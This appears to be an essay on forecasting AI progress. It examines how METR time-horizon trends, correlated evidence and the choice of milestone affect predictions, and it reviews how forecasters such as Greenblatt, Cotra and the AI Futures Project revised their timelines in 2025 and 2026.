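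Errors in the level of the trend affect forecasts the same way. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss proposes a tenfold correction to 80% horizons. That is 3.3 doublings, which delays every later date by 13 months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one. For a distant target, choosing the wrong growth rate changes the date by more than this.

Before the evidence, the average predicted wait for a one-month horizon was 41 months, halfway between the slow and fast hypotheses' predictions. It falls to 37 months if the probability of the fast hypothesis rises to 65%, and to 31 months if that probability rises to 92%. So a fivefold gain in eight months brings the forecast forward by between three and nine months, depending on how precisely METR measured the gain.

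### Ways to get the update wrong

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence several times. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of capability. Suppose each result, taken alone, favours a general acceleration by 3:1. If the three were independent, the combined ratio would be 27:1, and a forecaster who started at 50% would end at 96%. But all three consist mostly of checkable tasks, so reinforcement learning could have raised them together without a general acceleration.

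If the errors of n measures have a correlation of ρ, the measures count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three measures whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as only 1.15 independent measures, which gives a combined ratio of about 3.6:1 and a probability of 78%. By the same reasoning, WeirdML, the measure on which Epoch found no acceleration, deserves extra attention because it resembles the others least.

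Impressive releases also get more attention than ordinary ones. METR does not test every model, and by May 2026 it had published no horizons for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Even with complete coverage, a trend drawn through record-setting models would be slightly too high, because a model is more likely to set a record if measurement error raises its estimate. Among five equally capable agents, each measured with an independent error of half a doubling, the highest estimate would on average be 0.58 doublings too high, which is more than two months of progress at the fast rate. The bias would be smaller if the models shared some of the error, but testing more models each year would increase it and make the trend look steeper.

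Disappointing releases count as evidence too. In the first example, growth of 2.3 doublings raised the probability of the fast hypothesis to 92%. Growth of 0.84 doublings would have lowered it to 8%, and a forecaster who would have ignored that result can't justify the 92%. GPT-5 provided a real test. METR first measured its time horizon at 2 hours 18 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of the 8 hours that ryan_greenblatt had thought plausible by August 2025. With an error of about half a doubling, this shortfall nearly rules out a jump to 8 hours by that date.

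A single release can produce both an impressive figure and a disappointing one. When METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, a commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, noted that the model's 80% horizon was roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Anyone who changed a forecast because of the 12-hour estimate should also have taken the 80% horizon into account.

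A threshold effect is also easy to mistake for a change of trend. Suppose agents become worth using every day once their horizon reaches four hours. Starting from one hour, the slow trend gets there in 14 months and the fast one in 8. Both trends predict the crossing, so only its date helps distinguish them. The AI Futures Project noted in early 2026 that Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. Those sales are good evidence that agents had become useful in real work, but much weaker evidence that capability was growing faster.

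### What horizon would human-level AI need?

The calculations so far forecast a time horizon. Forecasting human-level AI also requires an assumption about which horizon corresponds to it, and that assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The horizon for human-level AI, a more demanding milestone, is even less clear.

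In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the fast rate, without any change in the trend. Lowering the requirement makes sense if Opus 4.6 could do more than its measured horizon suggested. But the AI Futures Project also shortened its estimate of the doubling time, partly because of the same model's long horizon. If that horizon was also why Kokotajlo found the model impressive, the same evidence shortened the forecast twice.

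There is a reasonable argument that the required horizon is fairly short. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, whereas teams routinely divide projects that last months. Many long software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* suggests something similar, but with a one-year horizon and only for tasks within the relevant field.

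METR's definition of a task adds to the uncertainty. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. If most year-long projects can also be divided, there may be few true year-long tasks to use in measuring a year-long horizon.

Other evidence suggests that even a very long software horizon might not be enough for human-level AI. METR has found that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Computer use therefore lags by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years if both horizons double every four months. An average success rate can also hide tasks that an agent fails every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. An agent could reach a one-month horizon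 and still always fail at some kinds of work that any competent professional can do.

This uncertainty greatly weakens the update. Suppose human-level AI definitely requires a one-year software horizon. It then arrives 44 months after agents reach a 1-hour horizon if the fast trend is correct, and 77 months after if the slow one is. The chance that it arrives within five years of the 1-hour horizon is therefore the chance that the fast trend is correct.

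Suppose the forecaster considers four possibilities equally likely: human-level AI requires a software horizon of one month, one year, or one hundred years, or no software horizon is sufficient. On the fast trend, agents reach the one-month and one-year horizons within five years, so the chance of human-level AI by then is 50%. On the slow trend, they reach only the one-month horizon, so the chance is 25%.

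| | Before the evidence | Fast trend at 65% | Fast trend at 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year horizon definitely required | 50% | 65% | 92% |
| Required horizon uncertain | 38% | 41% | 48% |

The same evidence raises the first forecast by 42 percentage points and the second by about 10. The four answers and their weights are invented, but the effect is general. If the required horizon is very short or unattainable, both trends lead to the same answer to the five-year question, so learning which trend is right doesn't change the forecast.

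Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, instead of time horizons. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The end point is less of a problem here, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. But the starting point is very uncertain. The wait would be 44 months if current uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and 13 months if it were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey.

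Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less persuasive because the same people chose the assumptions for all three. All three methods also forecast only when the Automated Coder will arrive, not how long the remaining progress to human-level AI will take.

### The recent trend or the long-run trend?

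The best reason to extrapolate the recent trend is that it reflects the methods companies now use. Most of the long-run record comes from models built before companies trained them to reason, and the earliest time horizons depend on tasks that take people a few seconds. The recent trend has also continued since people first noticed it, and Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the faster growth in time horizons in 2024 and 2025 did not require computing costs to rise faster than before. Progress may therefore depend less on growing spending than forecasters had assumed.

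In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's two main forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. One reason was that new models had continued the recent fast trend, which is the kind of evidence that should count. Another was the faster growth on METR's revised suite, which is a weaker reason because METR had changed the tasks.

The long-run trend has the advantage of covering more time and more kinds of progress. It includes several changes in how companies built models, and a forecast for the 2030s will probably have to cover several more, along with some slow periods. Kwa considers the long-run slope more important than any single model's horizon. The recent trend depends on fewer models, and the newest of them are the hardest to measure. Its main early cause, the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, may well have been temporary.

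Some doublings may also be harder than others. Nobody knows whether the range from a day to a month contains an easy stretch, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found below 30 minutes, or an especially hard one. This is a problem for both trends, but particularly for the recent one, which has covered a smaller range of task lengths.

Forecasters who trust the long-run rate should still account for the gains agents have already made. Kwa estimates that the original trend reaches a one-month horizon in 2030. With the same seven-month doubling time, but starting from the 27 hours METR measured in November 2026, agents reach it in mid-2028. Part of that difference may come from METR's new tasks, but most of it is probably the lasting effect of the fast period. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, written when Opus 4.6 was the leading model, gives 2029 for the same milestone. Starting from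 the fitted trend line instead of the latest measurement in effect treats the recent gains above the trend as noise, which is hard to justify after more than two years of faster growth.

The choice between the trends makes only a moderate difference over the next year or two. Starting from 27 hours, horizons would reach one month around October 2027 if they double every four months, about eight months earlier than if they double every seven. They would reach one year in December 2028 at the faster rate and in mid-2030 at the slower one. A sensible compromise is to rely mainly on the recent trend at first and give the long-run trend more weight later, since the causes of the fast pace are harder to sustain over many years. If horizons double every four months for one more year and every seven months after that, they reach one year in late 2029.

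## How forecasters changed their estimates, and how their predictions fared

A few forecasters have published estimates often enough to show how they weighed this evidence as it arrived. Many of their predictions about time horizons, benchmark scores and revenue can now be checked, but it is too early to judge their dates for human-level AI.

### Greenblatt's two reversals

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He thought a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring very fast gains that year. By August, after GPT-5 came out, he had seen no such gains, and he cut the two estimates to 15% and 45%.

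Greenblatt reached the lower figures by adding up the time each remaining step would take. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, so that agents could do one-month tasks with 80% reliability in four years. To reach that level by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. Automating all research engineering would then probably take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI research another 3 to 18 months. Full automation by 2029 therefore required both unusually fast doubling and unusually short later steps. He recognized that a dependable fast trend was also a reason to raise the 2033 figure, but he thought the absence of the jump was a stronger reason to lower it.

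Over the next six months, Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 did better than he had expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" stands for software engineering) gives his revised estimate from that spring. He put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, almost the same as his original estimate.

Much of Greenblatt's new evidence came from his own experiments. He gave agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of labour, and judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work after an hour or two of written guidance. Both projects were easy to test, so the agents could keep finding and fixing their own mistakes. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, and now thought they were about 20 times as long. On a research problem that depended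 on good ideas, the agents made only a few days' progress, or slightly more than a week's at best.

Greenblatt's forecast of the METR trend has held up better than this reversal suggests. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes, a doubling every 170 days gives about 24 hours by November 2026, when METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks again by then, so the close match may be partly luck. He was more wrong about how much agents could do on long, well-specified projects.

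A reader made a similar point in the comments on an AI Futures Project update. The trend line through Opus 4.6 reached one-month tasks at 80% reliability only about six months sooner than Greenblatt had forecast in August, yet his median date for full automation had moved two years earlier, to about early 2031. Greenblatt replied that he now expected AI to speed up research more, and faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons to start earlier. Most of his revision therefore came from assumptions about progress beyond the measured trend.

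One of Greenblatt's forecasts is close to its deadline. In November 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* said that by mid-2027 it would probably be clear that Anthropic's prediction was wrong. For early 2027, Greenblatt instead expected AI that roughly doubled the speed of research engineering and usually completed tasks that would take a skilled engineer at the company a full working day. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of delegated tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, so they had not yet reached the level he expected.

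### Cotra's predictions for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. At the time, Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40.

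Seven weeks later, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. The model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once, but only 4 of them reliably. Agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra expected ten more months of fast progress and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

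So far, the January forecast looks better than the March revision. METR's estimate of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median, and reaching 100 hours would take almost two more doublings in a few weeks. The comparison is inexact because the November tasks were harder and METR's estimate covers only public models. But in March Cotra more than quadrupled the forecast after one model whose horizon METR could measure only roughly.

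Cotra had also made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do in 2026, two each for playing games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. She gave the easier task in each pair an 80% chance and the harder one 20%. If those probabilities were right, AI should be able to do about five of the ten by the end of 2026 (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2).

In her August review on Planned Obsolescence, she judged that AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem. She thought it could probably do a third, making a simple visual novel with two hours of play, if given a good harness. Of the harder tasks, AI had managed only the publishable mathematics paper, and only "in spirit". In the card game Slay the Spire, agents with a specially built harness won 6 of 10 games at the lowest difficulty but none of the 21 they played two levels higher,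 which is far below the level of a strong human player.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her count supports this only weakly. She counted four successes by mid-August, two of them judgement calls, which is slightly ahead of the pace for a total of five, and three would have been on pace. Progress also varied widely by area, with mathematics well ahead of her predictions and logistics and video roughly on track. In January, several people whose views she respects had told her that the predictions were probably too optimistic.

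### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. The most likely year can come before the median when most of the probability is spread over the many years that follow. Many readers nonetheless took the title as the group's central forecast.

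Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's authors, reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, with about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

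The group's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had. The table shows how two of the group's forecasters have since revised their median dates for an Automated Coder (AC).

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

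Some readers lost confidence after the December change. In comments collected by the AI Futures Project, one reader read the change as a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and called it a drastic slowdown. Kokotajlo told another commenter that when the scenario came out, his median had been 2028 and Lifland's the early 2030s. The larger problem was that the group published its later dates a month after Opus 4.5 came out, just as programmers were discovering how useful agents had become.

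By April, the group had reversed direction, and its medians for TED-AI, which would surpass top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, had moved about a year and a half earlier. It had shortened its estimate of the doubling time, and Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need. The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that automated research would arrive even sooner, though it noted that many other researchers disagreed.

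In August, the AI Futures Project added two ways to forecast an AC that do not depend on time horizons. One extends the growth of coding uplift. The other uses the relationship between revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and the method extends that pattern until revenue reaches the level the forecasters would expect of a company that had just built an AC. The group acknowledged that revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

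The change in Lifland's median, from mid-2030 to January 2030, is tiny compared with his uncertainty. According to Lifland and colleagues, his 10th percentile for an AC was June 2027 and his 90th was October 2070. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030, and Halstead's ran from January 2027 to January 2050. Lifland chose dates later than the model's to allow for mistakes nobody had found. He had done the same with the group's first model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone. He chose 2030 instead, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

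The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts didn't make clear whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing it down, so some of the apparent changes may be due to forecasters answering a different question.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario's many concrete predictions gave its authors another way to check their forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. At a pace of 65%, something the scenario expects to take 12 months takes about 18.

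In February 2026, they gave the measurable predictions an overall grade of roughly 65%. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so the grade depends heavily on how the results are combined. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It did better on annualised revenue, predicting $18 billion for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

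Time horizons were the hardest prediction to grade. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published. The two figures differ because the published curve contained an error. A critic could still fairly judge the group by that curve, since it was the one readers saw.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure hid the most important failure. By the group's own estimate, AI's uplift to software research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and the overall figure mainly reflected benchmarks and data centres. The group replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up AI research, which uplift measures.

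By July, new data had raised the grade to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90%. Some predictions had failed. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, although the scenario had this happening by mid-2026, and survey results on how prominent AI was in the public's mind had barely changed. The group calculated that an AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace.

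### From under 4% to a forecast of 2027

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues made their largest revision. All of them expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers, in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, the group also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

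METR's report on Anthropic was their main reason. Its estimates implied that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The group estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, the scenario's prediction for a closely related measure had been its least accurate, although that comparison used the group's own estimates rather than METR's.

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of the group's simulated histories had a speed-up that large by November 2026. In those histories, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. The group also tried several simpler methods.

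| Method | Predicted date of an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research work that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

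Several of these methods use Anthropic's figures or its staff's opinions, so an error in those would shift several of the dates together.

Filtering the simulations assumes, first, that the 1.7 figure is correct. The estimates behind it were very uncertain, and METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is really 1.7 or more, and an assessment would report such a figure half the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The report then raises the probability to 29%. If the false-report rate is 1% instead of 5%, the probability rises to 68%. The filter in effect raises it to 100%. A forecaster could reasonably start well above 4%, but only by distrusting the model that produced the 4%, which would also be a reason to put less trust in the simulations that pass the filter.

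The second assumption is that the surviving histories explain the speed-up correctly. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The preliminary test of Opus 5's research taste supports that, though only for tasks with verifiable answers. METR's and Epoch AI's tests of open-ended work, which agents mostly failed, count against it. If AI instead sped up research mainly by writing code, it would be further from being an SAR at the same speed-up of 1.7.

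The size of the revision is defensible if METR's estimate is sound. Lifland's August forecast gave an AC perhaps a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and an SAR could be no more likely, since it must also be an AC. If he gave an SAR 10%, moving to 50% requires evidence that is nine times as likely if an SAR arrives in 2027 as it is if one does not. Davidson also shortened his timelines, because AI seemed to be already contributing more, and improving faster, than he had thought.

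In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028.

### Forecasters with longer timelines

People who expected slow progress have revised their views as well. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying the new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, presents this as a complete reversal. Karpathy did reverse his opinion of coding agents, but his December remarks were about his own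 profession and gave no new date to replace the decade.

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, released a video early in 2026 explaining why experts' timelines had grown longer, just as opinion was starting to shift. In July, he listed what had changed his mind and concluded that his own timelines had shortened by about a year. He had been wrong about when agents would become useful and how fast revenue would grow. Time horizons had kept doubling every four months, but he had expected that, so he did not count it as a reason to revise.

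Wiblin also withdrew an argument for slower progress. In January, he had suggested that more than half of 2025's gains came from using more computation for each answer, which would eventually make agents cost more than people. Redwood Research then found that, as METR's tasks grew longer, successful agents still cost only about 3% as much as human workers. Wiblin cautioned that this was only one analysis of one benchmark, but he no longer expected cost to be a serious limit over the next few years.

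Wiblin still thinks AI may take until the mid-2030s to automate its own research. Nobody knows how much training on checkable tasks improves other abilities, and by 2030 the AI industry may be buying so many of the world's chips that its computing power can no longer grow as quickly. In July he was slightly surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics, but that judgement soon looked too cautious. Within six weeks, Cotra counted more than a dozen open questions that agents had settled.

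Other forecasts from early 2026 also had relatively long timelines. In February, METR published a simple model by Thomas Kwa that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. That spring, Cotra's median estimate was that by early 2030 a company would do better to dismiss its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt's median for nearly the same milestone was early 2031. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast had popularised the view that AI could not do most jobs without major advances such as the ability to keep learning, had a shorter timeline by November. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

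### Did forecasters react too much or too little?

Todd (2026) makes the broadest comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scoring several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and Todd finds that what they predicted for the next six months usually happened within 6 to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts also underestimated progress, although critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

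In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Their errors, like those in *AI 2027*, suggest that AI became valuable to customers at a lower level of measured capability than people had assumed.

Frequent changes of mind are not good evidence of overreaction. If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question is settled, where p is the starting probability. For a starting probability of 25%, that is 0.19. Greenblatt's move from 25% to 15% and back to 26% adds up to 0.02, after almost a third of the time to his deadline, so he moved less than a consistent forecaster might have. Cotra's jump from 24 hours to more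 than 100 is more likely to have been an overreaction, because it depended so much on one imprecise measurement.

Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint about the response to METR's report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months, so he thinks forecasters should have made much of their adjustment before METR confirmed it. A forecaster who expects the next report to shorten their timelines should shorten them now. The AI Futures Project moved its dates closer in April, August and November, which could mean it was adjusting too slowly. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.
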